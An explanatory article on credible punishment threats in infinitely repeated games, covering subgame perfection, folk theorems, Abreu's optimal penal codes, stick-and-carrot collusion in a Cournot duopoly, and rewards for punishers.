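# Credible punishment threats in repeated games and their renegotiation

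## Repeated games and what makes a threat credible

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again and can react to what happened before. Economists use repeated games to explain how rival firms, neighbouring countries or farmers who share a pasture can keep to an agreement that no court enforces. Each party refrains from cheating today because the others would punish it later.

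Punishment usually hurts the punisher too. A firm that floods its market to ruin a cartel partner who cheated also ruins its own profit, and it cannot undo the cheating. If the partner expects the firm not to follow through, the threat will not deter it. A threat is credible if the player who made it would still want to carry it out when the time came.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in the 1950s, with bargaining and nuclear deterrence in mind. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), written for that year's economics prize, describes two of his ideas about what holds people to their word. One is to destroy one's own way out, as a general does by burning the bridges behind his troops. The other is the prospect of further dealings, because a party that cheats now loses the later agreements that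 mutual trust would have made possible. The theory of repeated games makes the second idea precise.

### A prisoner's dilemma, played once and played again

The stage game is the one-shot game that the players repeat. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) uses the following version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

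| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Two players who meet only once and care only about these payoffs therefore both defect and get 0, though they could have had 2 each. If they could sign a binding contract to cooperate, with a penalty of more than 1 for breaking it, neither would gain by defecting and each would get 2 even in a single meeting. Without such a contract, players in a repeated game have to deter defection by penalizing each other in later rounds.

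Suppose now that the two play round after round, with no fixed last round. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one round later and 0.81 if it comes two rounds later. δ usually represents patience, but it can also represent the probability that there is a next round, as Benoît and Krishna (1996) mention in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*. Two perfectly patient players whose relationship has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round should also use δ = 0.9, and they will play ten rounds on average. If the players are impatient and the relationship may also end, δ is the patience weight multiplied by the probability of another round. Long gaps between meetings, or a high chance that dealings will end for some outside reason, lower δ and so make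 cooperation harder to sustain.

A stream of payoffs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on has the average payoff

(1 − δ)(x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ puts the total on the scale of a single round. A player who gets 2 in every round has an average payoff of 2, and one who gets 3 in the first round and 0 afterward has an average payoff of 0.3 when δ is 0.9.

A history is the record of everything both players have done so far. A strategy is a plan that assigns an action to every possible history, including histories that would never come about if everyone followed their plans. In a game of three rounds with two actions per player, a player can face 21 different histories (one at the start, four after the first round, sixteen after the second), which makes 2²¹, or about two million, strategies. If the game has no last round, the number of strategies is infinite.

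The continuation of a pair of strategies after some history is the play that they prescribe from there on, with the payoffs it brings. Farrell and Maskin split the average payoff at any point into two parts:

average payoff = (1 − δ) × payoff in this round + δ × average payoff of the continuation.

At δ = 0.9, the present round counts for a tenth of the total payoff and the continuation for nine tenths. Cheating raises the present payoff, so a punishment has to lower the continuation payoff by enough to outweigh that gain.

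### A threat that deters but is not credible

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching strategies while the other player's strategy stays the same. A successful threat never has to be carried out, so the harm it would do to the punisher doesn't affect whether the strategies are an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium can therefore depend on a threat that the player making it would not want to carry out.

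In 1965 Reinhard Selten, building on Schelling's analysis, proposed a stricter test called subgame perfect equilibrium. A strategy profile (one strategy for each player) passes if no single player gains by deviating after any history, including histories that would never occur if all players followed their strategies.

The difference shows up in tit for tat, a strategy that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous with his tournaments in the 1980s. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. If both players follow it and δ is 0.9, they cooperate in every round and average 2. If one of them defects once and then returns to tit for tat, the two take turns defecting. The player who defected first gets 3, then −1, then 3 again, and so on, which averages (3 − δ)/(1 + δ), or about 1.1. Defecting in every round averages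 only 0.3. No other plan beats 2 either, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow tit for tat.

But tit for tat requires the victim of a first defection to retaliate, which starts the same alternation from the victim's side, with payoffs of 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, an average of about 1.1. If the victim cooperates instead, the offender, who copies the victim's last move, also cooperates, and both earn 2 in every round from then on. The victim does better by forgiving, so the threat of retaliation is not credible and the equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

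Making the players more patient does not solve this problem. Retaliation deters cheating only if (3 − δ)/(1 + δ) is at most 2, which requires δ to be at least 1/3. The victim is willing to retaliate only if the same expression is at least 2, which requires δ to be at most 1/3. The threat therefore meets both conditions only when δ is exactly 1/3.

Defecting in every round, whatever has happened, passes Selten's test. Defection is the best reply to defection within each round, and cooperating now gains nothing later if the other player will defect anyway. The players can use this equilibrium as a threat. They cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect forever. Game theorists call this grim trigger, and it is subgame perfect in the prisoner's dilemma if δ is high enough. But subgame perfection rules out only deviations by a single player, and Farrell and Maskin doubt that two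 players who can talk to each other would carry out a punishment that hurts them both.

### Checking one deviation at a time

Verifying subgame perfection directly would require checking infinitely many histories and, after each one, infinitely many other strategies a player could switch to. Under the one-shot deviation principle, it is enough to check departures in which a player deviates from the strategy in a single round and follows it again from the next round on. If no such departure raises the player's payoff after any history, then longer or more complicated departures don't either.

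*Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes from the London School of Economics, proves that if a player can gain by departing from the strategy at several points, there is also a profitable one-shot deviation, which is a departure in a single round. The proof works backwards, starting by undoing the last departure. If the gain disappears, that departure was profitable by itself. If the gain survives, the proof undoes the departure before it, and so on, until either the gain disappears or only one departure is left, which is still profitable.

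A plan with infinitely many departures needs an extra step. Discounting makes distant payoffs so small that all the departures after some late date together account for at most half of the gain. Removing them leaves a finite number of departures that is still profitable, so the first argument applies. Without discounting, the principle can fail. The notes give the example of a person who chooses *a* or *b* in every round forever, and who receives 1 if she chooses *a* infinitely many times and 0 otherwise. Always choosing *b* is a mistake, but no single switch to *a* improves on it.

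In the prisoner's dilemma, where a player has only one alternative to the prescribed action, the principle leaves one inequality for each player in each situation:

(1 − δ) × payoff now from complying + δ × continuation after complying

≥ (1 − δ) × payoff now from deviating + δ × continuation after deviating.

A situation, in this sense, is a set of histories after which the strategies prescribe the same continuation. Under tit for tat only the last round matters, so all the histories fall into four situations. With δ at 0.9, the inequality gives these results:

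| What happened in the last round | Average from complying | Average from deviating once |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 1.1 |
| Only this player defected | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only the other defected | 1.1 | 2 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0.9 |

Tit for tat fails in the last two rows, and failing in either one would be enough to rule it out. Grim trigger needs only two checks, one for histories in which nobody has defected and one for all other histories.

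### The folk theorem

The other players punish someone most harshly by choosing the actions that minimize the payoff from that player's best reply. This minimized payoff is the player's minmax payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply is always to defect, which gives 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, so the minmax payoff is 0. No equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player a lower average payoff than this, because the player could always secure the minmax payoff by playing a best reply in every round. Payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff are called individually rational.

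Payoffs are feasible if the players can reach them by mixing outcomes of the stage game, for instance by alternating between two of them. If player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects in every second round, patient players average close to 2.5 and 0.5. These payoffs are poor for player 2, but they are feasible, and they are individually rational because 0.5 is more than 0.

According to the folk theorem, any feasible and individually rational payoffs can be the average payoffs of an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game if the players are patient enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, these include 2 for each player, 2.5 for one and 0.5 for the other, and payoffs barely better than those from permanent defection. One player can get almost 8/3 while the other gets almost 0. The theorem shows that patient players can cooperate but gives no reason to expect that they will, since permanent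 defection remains an equilibrium at every δ.

The folk theorem got its name because several game theorists in the 1950s believed that rational players could cooperate if a game went on for long enough, but nobody had published a general proof. Robert Aumann supplied one in 1959 for players who care about their long-run average payoff and do not discount. His result concerned Nash equilibrium, where threats need not be credible. In the simplest version of the proof, the other players hold a deviator down to the minmax payoff for ever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) observe in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that the punishers may have no interest in carrying out this threat.

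Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder threat. After a deviation, the players revert permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. The punishment is credible because nobody gains by leaving such an equilibrium. (Friedman was concerned only with Nash equilibria of the repeated game, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that his strategies are subgame perfect.) However, this threat supports only outcomes that every player prefers to the stage-game equilibrium. This limit doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection already holds both players to their minmax payoff of 0. But firms that compete by choosing quantities still earn positive profits in the one-shot equilibrium, and a flooded market can push those profits down to zero, so harsher threats than Friedman's exist.

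Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and also Ariel Rubinstein, showed in 1976 that credible threats can support all individually rational payoffs if players do not discount future payoffs. Discounting makes this harder because players give less weight to punishments in the far future. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, a round of punishment leaves the victim with 0 and the punisher with −2, so the punisher needs a strong reason to go ahead. Fudenberg and Maskin nevertheless proved that in any two-player game, every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs is the average payoff of some subgame perfect equilibrium once δ is close enough to 1. For three or more players, they added a condition on the range of feasible payoffs that makes it possible to reward those who punish.

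All these results with discounting assume that δ is constant. Benoît and Krishna describe a prisoner's dilemma without a last round in which δ starts near 1 and falls towards 1/2. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 0, and defecting against a cooperator 5. Late in the game, the immediate gain of 3 from cheating exceeds the value of all later cooperation, which is only about 2 when δ is near 1/2. Cooperation then breaks down, and because the players foresee this, they cannot sustain it earlier either, however patient they are at the start. If defecting against a cooperator pays 4 instead of 5, players who are patient enough at the start can again reach any feasible and individually rational payoffs.

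## How harsh a credible punishment can be

The folk theorem is about players who are almost perfectly patient. When δ is fixed at, say, 0.3 or 0.5, how much the players can cooperate depends on how harshly they can punish. A harsher punishment deters players from more tempting deviations, or deters less patient players from the same deviation, as long as the players would still carry out the punishment.

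### Nash reversion

Friedman's permanent switch to a stage-game equilibrium is called Nash reversion, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is grim trigger. Players who always cooperate average 2, while a player who defects gets 3 once and 0 in every later round. Neither player gains by defecting if

2 ≥ (1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 0,

which holds when δ is at least 1/3. Grim trigger is therefore subgame perfect from δ = 1/3 upward.

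Farrell and Maskin also study a duopoly in which two firms sell the same good and simultaneously choose how much to produce (Cournot competition). Production costs nothing, and the price is 2 − X, where X is the firms' total output. A firm that produces *a* while its rival produces *b* therefore earns *a*(2 − *a* − *b*). This formula still applies when X is more than 2, so the price is negative and both firms lose money. A negative price is easier to picture if 2 − X is read as the price minus the cost of a unit, since firms can sell below cost.

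The firms' joint profit is highest when X is 1. If each produces 1/2, the price is 1 and each earns 1/2. But a firm's best reply to a rival that produces *b* is (2 − *b*)/2, which earns (2 − *b*)²/4. If the rival keeps to 1/2, the best reply is 3/4, which earns 9/16. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm produces 2/3, the price is 2/3, and each earns 4/9.

Under Nash reversion, a firm that cheats gains 9/16 − 1/2 = 1/16 once and loses 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18 in every later round. The threat sustains collusion if

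1/2 ≥ (1 − δ) × 9/16 + δ × 4/9,

which requires δ to be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, shows that the threshold rises towards 1 as the number of firms grows. By its formula, three firms need a δ of 4/7 and ten firms need about 0.75.

In the prisoner's dilemma, reversion already holds both players to their minmax payoff of 0, so no threat can make them cooperate in every round if δ is below 1/3. In the duopoly, a firm's minmax payoff is also 0, because it cannot make a profit when its rival produces 2. But reversion leaves a cheating firm with 4/9 per round, eight ninths of what it earned by colluding. If the firms could credibly hold a cheating firm to 0, collusion would require only 1/2 ≥ (1 − δ) × 9/16, which is true when δ is at least 1/9.

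A threat by the firms to flood the market forever would not be credible. If both produced 2 in every round, each would lose 4 per round and would do better to stop producing. A punishment harsher than reversion must give the firms a reason to keep carrying it out.

### One punishment for each player

The economist Dilip Abreu worked out how to find the harshest credible punishments for any given δ. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) describes strategies in terms of paths, which list what every player does in each round. A simple strategy profile consists of an initial path and one punishment path for each player, so a two-player game needs three paths. The players follow the initial path until someone deviates, and then they start that player's punishment path. The same rule applies during a punishment, so if player 1 deviates from player 1's own punishment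 path, the players restart it, and if player 1 deviates from player 2's, they switch to player 1's.

The punishment does not depend on the size or timing of the offence. A firm that produces slightly too much faces the same punishment as one that floods the market or one that refuses to help punish its rival. In Abreu's words, there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime", because a punishment that deters the most profitable deviation also deters all the others.

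By the one-shot deviation principle, a simple strategy profile is subgame perfect if, at every point on every path, each player *i* satisfies

payoff from staying on the path ≥ (1 − δ) × best payoff from deviating now + δ × *w*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the average payoff that player *i* gets from their own punishment path.

A lower *w*ᵢ makes this condition easier to meet. An optimal penal code punishes each player with that player's worst subgame perfect equilibrium, which gives the lowest possible *w*ᵢ. Abreu proved that an optimal penal code can sustain any path that some subgame perfect equilibrium can sustain, however complicated that equilibrium's threats are.

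When player 1 deviates from a subgame perfect equilibrium, the play that follows is itself an equilibrium, so it gives player 1 at least as high a payoff as player 1's worst equilibrium does. If the players switch to that worst equilibrium instead, deviating becomes no more attractive, so player 1 still complies. The players can make the same replacement for every player and every deviation, including deviations from the worst equilibria themselves. This leaves only the original path and one punishment path for each player.

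The argument assumes that each player has a worst equilibrium. No equilibrium pays a player less than the minmax payoff, so each player's equilibrium payoffs have a greatest lower bound, but they could approach this bound without reaching it. Discounting rules this out when the players have finitely many actions. Suppose the payoffs to player 1 from a sequence of equilibrium paths approach the bound. Infinitely many of these paths must agree on the first round, infinitely many of those must also agree on the second, and continuing this way defines a limit path. Paths that agree for enough rounds have nearly the same discounted payoffs, so the limit path pays player 1 exactly the bound. Deviations remain unprofitable on the limit path because following each equilibrium path pays at least as much as deviating, and this inequality still holds in the limit. Without discounting the argument fails,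 since two paths can agree for any finite number of rounds and still have different long-run averages.

The harshest punishments tend to be worst at the start. After the first round of player 1's worst equilibrium, the remaining play is also an equilibrium, so it must give player 1 at least *w*₁. The first round can therefore give player 1 at most *w*₁. It gives exactly *w*₁ in grim trigger, where the payoff is 0 in every round of the punishment. If the first round gives less, later rounds must average more than *w*₁.

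The payoff *w*₁ also has a lower limit. In the first round of the punishment, player 1 can play a best reply instead of complying, which restarts the punishment. For player 1 to comply, *w*₁ must be at least as high as the payoff from that best reply in that round. The others can lower *w*₁ only by choosing actions against which even the best reply earns little.

### The stick and the carrot

Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, applied this approach to markets in which identical firms choose quantities. Abreu found that the harshest symmetric punishment, meaning one in which all firms produce the same amount, has two phases. The firms overproduce heavily for one round (the stick), then return for good to the most profitable collusion that the threat of this punishment can sustain (the carrot). If any firm deviates in either phase, the punishment starts again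 from the stick.

In the duopoly with price 2 − X, suppose that each firm produces 5/6 in the stick round:

| | Collusion | Stick |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each firm | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Price | 1 | 1/3 |
| Profit from complying | 1/2 | 5/18 |
| Output in the best deviation | 3/4 | 7/12 |
| Profit from the best deviation | 9/16 | 49/144 |
| Gain from deviating | 1/16 | 1/16 |

A firm that complies, in either kind of round, earns the collusive 1/2 in the next round. A firm that deviates earns 5/18 in the next round, because a stick follows, and from then on it earns 1/2 again. So a deviation brings 1/16 now and costs 1/2 − 5/18 = 2/9 one round later. It does not pay if

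δ × 2/9 ≥ 1/16,

which means that δ must be at least 9/32, or about 0.28. Nash reversion needs 0.53. Azacis and Collie (2017), in *Taxation and the sustainability of collusion*, give both thresholds for any duopoly with linear demand and a constant unit cost.

The carrot is what makes the stick credible. In the stick round a firm would like to cut its output from 5/6 to 7/12, which would raise its profit by 1/16. If the firms had to produce 5/6 forever, it would do so at once, as it would have nothing to lose. But because collusion resumes only after a stick round in which both firms comply, a firm that cuts its output has to go through another stick round before it earns 1/2 again. This holds for the innocent firm as well as the guilty one. (Subgame perfection ignores the fact that both would gain by agreeing to skip the stick.)

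At δ = 9/32, a firm's average payoff from the start of the punishment is

23/32 × 5/18 + 9/32 × 1/2 = 49/144,

or about 0.34, compared with 0.44 under Nash reversion. It equals the profit from the best deviation in the stick round, so the punishment is exactly as harsh as a firm will put up with.

A milder or harsher stick would require more patience. If each firm produced 0.8 in the stick round, cheating on the collusion would cost less, and deterring it would take a δ of about 0.35. If each produced 0.9, the threat would easily deter cheating on the collusion, but the firms would be more tempted to avoid the stick, and preventing that would take a δ of about 0.38. At 5/6 the two temptations are equally strong. Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel (2012), in *Optimal Collusion with Limited Liability*, prove that this balance is necessary at the lowest possible δ in a wide class of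 markets. If one temptation were more than deterred, the firms could adjust the stick slightly to make the other easier to deter, and could then collude at a lower δ.

They also show that spreading the punishment over several rounds does not lower the threshold, provided nothing limits how much firms can lose in a single round. Discounting weakens any later part of the punishment, so the firms do best to put all of it in the first round.

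### Less patient and more patient firms

A prisoner's dilemma offers only two actions, and below δ = 1/3 cooperation collapses entirely. Firms can choose any output, so firms that are too impatient for full collusion can still hold their output somewhat below the one-shot level. Azacis and Collie derive the best such outputs under both kinds of punishment. In the duopoly with price 2 − X, each firm produces 2(9 − 5δ)/(27 − 3δ) under Nash reversion. With a stick and carrot, each produces 2(9 − 8δ)/27 when colluding and 2(9 + 8δ)/27 in the stick round. These formulas apply up to the thresholds for full collusion and give the following profits:

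| δ | Profit of each firm, Nash reversion | Profit of each firm, stick and carrot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 0.1 | 0.463 | 0.477 |
| 0.2 | 0.478 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.489 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.496 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Even at δ = 0.2, a stick-and-carrot punishment gets the firms about nine tenths of the way from the one-shot profit to the full collusive profit, compared with about six tenths for reversion.

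More patient firms value the carrot more, so they will accept a harsher stick to get it. At δ = 1/2, the harshest symmetric punishment requires each firm to produce 1 in the stick round. This drives the price to 0, and the average payoff from the punishment is 1/4. At δ = 8/9, each firm can credibly produce 2 and lose 4 in that round. Later profits just offset this loss, so the average payoff is 0. This is the minmax payoff, so no punishment of any kind could be harsher.

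### When firms can lose only so much

The threshold of 9/32 depends on firms being able to make losses when they flood the market. MIT OpenCourseWare instead assumes that the price cannot fall below zero. If production also costs nothing, a firm can flood the market so heavily that its rival earns nothing whatever the rival does, and the flood costs each firm only its lost profits. Neither firm then gains by avoiding the punishment. Cheating gains a firm 1/16 and costs it 1/2 in the next round, so two firms can collude fully when δ is at least 1/8.

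The chapter shows that when the cost per unit is small, firms can punish even more harshly by producing large amounts that sell for nothing. The loss in the stick round can cancel out all later profits from collusion, bringing the average payoff down to 0. The threshold for two firms is then 1/9, the lowest that any punishment could achieve. Azacis and Collie avoid these cases by assuming the unit cost is high enough to keep the price positive even during the punishment.

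The same chapter also considers price wars that last several rounds and restart if a firm deviates. A price war that brings the average payoff down to 0 deters cheating exactly as well as a single stick round that does the same, because only the average matters to a firm considering cheating. A long, mild price war can therefore be as good a threat as a short, severe one.

In other markets, a limit on losses does make collusion harder. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues mention price regulation, limited production capacity and investors who will not tolerate large losses as sources of such a limit. When the limit rules out the best one-round stick, firms can partly compensate by punishing for longer. But a delayed loss deters less than an immediate one, so the δ required for collusion usually stays above what it would be without the limit. They cite a study of petrol prices in Quebec, where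 the provincial government had set a minimum price. Price wars there became milder but lasted longer, and average margins hardly changed.

In a linear example, the only limit on punishment is that prices cannot be negative. With two or three firms, this limit never hinders collusion. If there are six or more firms, costs are low and products are similar, one round at a price of zero is too mild to sustain full collusion at any δ, and the firms need a longer punishment.

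### Limits of the theory

The stick-and-carrot result covers only punishments that treat all firms alike. According to the blog post *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), whenever the best symmetric punishment leaves firms with more than their minmax payoff, a harsher asymmetric one exists. In the duopoly with price 2 − X, the best symmetric punishment does so at every δ below 8/9. Allowing asymmetric punishments could therefore lower the threshold for full collusion below 9/32, but not below 1/9.

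Asymmetric punishments are much harder to describe. The blog post quotes Abreu's remark that they "have a rather complicated structure". A firm's output may keep changing from round to round, and the firm that earns more early on may earn less later. In *On Globally Optimal Punishments in the Repeated Cournot Game*, Delbono and Lambertini find that in a linear market, a one-round stick can be as harsh as any credible punishment for large cartels, while small cartels may need two rounds of punishment to match that harshness.

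Abreu's theory also covers only pure strategies, in which players do not choose their actions at random. This matters in games where an opponent can hold a player to the lowest payoff only by being unpredictable. For example, if one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails, the other player's best defence is to toss a coin. Randomizing is hard to enforce because a player must be willing to take each action in the mix, and others usually see only the action that came up. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the duopoly, pure strategies are enough to hold a player to the minmax payoff.

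A further assumption is that the players move simultaneously within each round. If they move in turn, a single punishment per player may not be enough, as Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, show with a game of two rounds. In the first round, player 1 should choose an action that pays player 1 −1 and player 2 10. Player 1 has two ways to deviate:

- The "safe" deviation (a label added here) pays each player 2 and ends the round.
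- The "risky" deviation lets player 2 respond. Player 2 can accept it, which pays each player 5, or retaliate, which pays player 1 nothing and player 2 3.

In the second round the players can coordinate on any common payoff between 1 and 5. If player 1 behaves well, both get 5 in that round, so player 1's total is 4.

If player 2 accepted the risky deviation, player 1 would gain 6 immediately, and the second round can reduce player 1's payoff by at most 4. Player 2 therefore has to retaliate, which lowers player 2's first-round payoff by 2. To make retaliation worthwhile, the second-round payoff must be at least 3 after player 2 retaliates, compared with 1 if player 2 accepts. It must also be no more than 4, or player 1 would gain from the risky deviation. After the safe deviation, the second-round payoff must be no more than 2. No single second-round payoff meets all these conditions, so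 the players have to punish player 1 differently for the two deviations.

Abreu's result avoids this problem when moves are simultaneous, because nobody can respond to a deviation until the next round. It also requires every player to see exactly what the others did, which members of real cartels often cannot do.

### Computing penal codes

For most games, nobody has a formula for the worst equilibria, but computers can approximate them. The standard method goes back to work by Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti in 1990. It starts with a set of average payoffs large enough to include those of every equilibrium. It keeps only the payoffs that the players could get by choosing some actions now and receiving payoffs from the set later, without giving anyone a reason to deviate. It then repeats this step with the smaller set. The payoffs that survive every repetition are the equilibrium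 payoffs, and an optimal penal code would punish each player with that player's lowest payoff among them.

Penal codes become simpler when players can pay each other money. Kranz (2012), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, illustrates this with a lopsided prisoner's dilemma:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4, 2 | −3, 6 |
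| **Player 1 defects** | 5, −1 | 0, 1 |

Mutual defection again holds both players to their minmax payoffs, so grim trigger is an optimal penal code. It keeps player 1 cooperating if δ is at least 0.2, but player 2 only if δ is at least 0.8, because player 2 earns less from cooperation, gains more by defecting and suffers less from the punishment. Without payments, the players cannot cooperate in every round at δ = 0.7. They can still cooperate in three of every four rounds if player 2 defects against a cooperating player 1 in the fourth, which makes the arrangement more attractive to player 2.

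Payments solve the problem more directly. Suppose player 1 pays 1.5/δ to player 2 at the start of every round from the second onward. Discounted to the round before, each payment is worth 1.5, so cooperation gives player 1 an average payoff of 2.5 and player 2 one of 3.5. Both players cooperate if δ is at least 0.5. Player 1 keeps paying because a refusal would trigger permanent defection.

In a later version of the paper, Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) show that players who can make such payments and care only about their expected earnings need only one cooperative phase, plus one punishment phase for each player. A player who cheats can pay a fine, and cooperation then resumes. The harshest punishment is used only if the player refuses to pay, and its severity limits how large the fine can be.

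Payments before the first round can divide the total gains between the players in any way that leaves each with at least their worst equilibrium payoff. With two players, three numbers therefore determine the whole set of equilibrium payoffs: the highest total payoff and the lowest payoff for each player. Goldlücke and Kranz give algorithms that compute these numbers exactly when each player has finitely many actions and everyone can see what the others did. Their results are also useful when players cannot pay each other, because the payoffs achievable with transfers are an upper bound on those achievable without them.

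## Why those who punish must be rewarded

In the duopoly's stick round, both firms suffer equally and then return to collusion. In many other games, punishing an offender hurts the punisher more than it hurts the offender, and more than the offence did. The threat of being punished for failing to punish may then not be enough to make the punisher go ahead.

### Why threats alone can fail

Fudenberg and Maskin illustrate the problem with a game of this kind:

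| | Player 2 chooses C | Player 2 chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Player 1 chooses D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

A player can hold the other to the minmax payoff of 0 by choosing D, but gets −2 if the other responds with C.

By the folk theorem, patient players should be able to sustain an average of 0.1 each, for instance by both choosing C in 55 per cent of rounds and D in the rest. In a round where both should choose D, a player gains 1 by choosing C instead.

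Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein's proofs for players who do not discount use a chain of threats. The other player holds the offender to 0 just long enough to cancel the offender's gain, which takes about 10 rounds if the offender loses 0.1 per round. The punisher loses about 20 over those rounds, and so will refuse unless refusing would lead to about 220 rounds of punishment. Whoever must carry out those 220 rounds has to face about 4,600 rounds for refusing, and so on.

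Discounting breaks this chain. At δ = 0.99, losing 0.1 in every round forever is only as bad as losing 10 today. The punisher would therefore rather accept permanent punishment than lose about 20 by punishing the first offence. If δ is closer to 1, the chain still breaks, but at a later link.

Punishers do not need a reward in every game. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) shows that threats are enough if the players can minmax each other without randomizing and each player gets more than their own minmax payoff while punishing someone else. If either condition fails, punishers may need a reward.

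### Two players: mutual punishment

For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin replace the chain with a single punishment that both players carry out together:

1. The players follow the agreed actions until someone deviates.
2. After a deviation, both players minmax each other for *N* rounds and then return to the agreed actions.
3. If either player deviates during those rounds, the *N* rounds start again.

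Let *v* be a player's average payoff from the agreement and *m* the player's payoff in a round of mutual punishment. With minmax payoffs set to 0, *m* is at most 0. The average payoff from the start of the punishment is

*w* = (1 − δᴺ)*m* + δᴺ*v*.

The strategies are subgame perfect if two conditions hold for each player:

*v* > (1 − δ) × highest payoff in the stage game + δ*w*,

*w* > 0.

The first condition ensures that neither player gains by cheating on the agreement. The second makes both players willing to carry out the punishment. A player who shirks gets at most 0 in that round, because the other player is minmaxing, and then faces the whole punishment again. Shirking is therefore worth at most δ*w*, which is less than *w* when *w* is positive.

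A longer punishment lowers *w*, which makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder. When δ is close to 1, each extra round lowers *w* only slightly, so the players can lengthen the punishment until it just deters cheating while *w* is still above 0.

In the example, one round of punishment is enough at δ = 0.99. Both players choose D and get −1, then return to an average of 0.1, so *w* is 0.089. Cheating on the agreement yields at most 0.098, which is less than 0.1, and shirking during the punishment yields 0.088, which is less than *w*. In the duopoly, one round of mutual minmaxing is the harshest stick of the previous section.

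### Three or more players: a bonus for punishers

With three players, there may be no combination of actions that minmaxes all of them at once. Players 2 and 3 might be able to minmax player 1 only with actions that leave player 2 a good reply. The players then have to punish one offender at a time, and the offender's suffering no longer coincides with the punishers'.

Fudenberg and Maskin solve this with a permanent bonus. They first choose a payoff for each player that is above the minmax payoff but below what the player gets from the agreement. Call this the player's reduced payoff. The strategies then have three phases:

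1. The players follow the agreed actions until someone, say player 1, deviates.
2. The others minmax player 1 for a fixed number of rounds.
3. From then on, player 1 gets the reduced payoff, and every other player gets their own reduced payoff plus a small bonus.

If any player deviates in the second or third phase, the players start the second phase again with that player as the offender.

Player 1 has no reason to resist, because even the best reply yields only 0 while the others are minmaxing, and resisting delays the third phase. There are enough minmax rounds to cancel any player's gain from a single deviation in the first or third phase.

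A punisher, say player 2, compares two futures. Complying means some costly rounds followed by the bonus forever. Shirking means that player 2 becomes the next offender and never gets the bonus. The cost of complying is limited because the minmax phase has a fixed length, but the value of the bonus grows without limit as δ approaches 1. If punishing costs 2 in each of ten rounds, the total cost is at most 20. A bonus of 0.1 per round is worth 10 at the time it starts if δ is 0.99, and 100 if δ is 0.999. (A bonus also gives punishers a reason not to forgive the offender, which matters if the players can renegotiate.)

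Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, credit Peter Sørensen with finding a small error in the proof. The reduced payoffs have to be worse than the agreement for every player at once, and some agreements make this impossible. If the players are dividing a fixed sum, for instance, one player's loss is always another's gain. Abreu and colleagues repair the proof by choosing a separate set of payoffs to follow each player's punishment, so that only the offender has to end up with less than under the agreement.

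### Rewarding the punishers without rewarding the offender

The bonus works only if the players can give it to the punishers and withhold it from the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee this by assuming full dimensionality, which means that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. For three players, the set must be a solid rather than a flat surface or a line. From any point inside the solid, the players can slightly raise or lower one player's payoff without changing the others'.

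In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), three players always receive identical payoffs. Each has two actions. All three get 1 if they all choose the same action, and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, so the minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame perfect equilibrium has an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are.

To see why, consider the probability with which each player chooses the first action. At least two of these three probabilities must be on the same side of 1/2 (or equal to it). The remaining player can choose the action that those two favour, and all three then match with a probability of at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So in any round, someone can secure at least 1/4. If *w* is the lowest equilibrium payoff, that player can get at least 1/4 now and *w* afterwards, which gives

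*w* ≥ (1 − δ) × 1/4 + δ*w*,

and therefore *w* ≥ 1/4. The players can reach exactly 1/4 if each of them tosses a coin in every round. They cannot go lower because someone would have to pass up a good reply, and there is no way to punish that player without punishing everyone, or to reward the others without rewarding that player.

Abreu and colleagues prove the folk theorem under a weaker condition than full dimensionality, which is that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Two players' payoffs are equivalent if one player's payoff always equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the other's, so that both rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, the same way. Three players who divide a fixed sum violate full dimensionality, because any two shares determine the third. But they can still meet the weaker condition, because one player can gain at another's expense.

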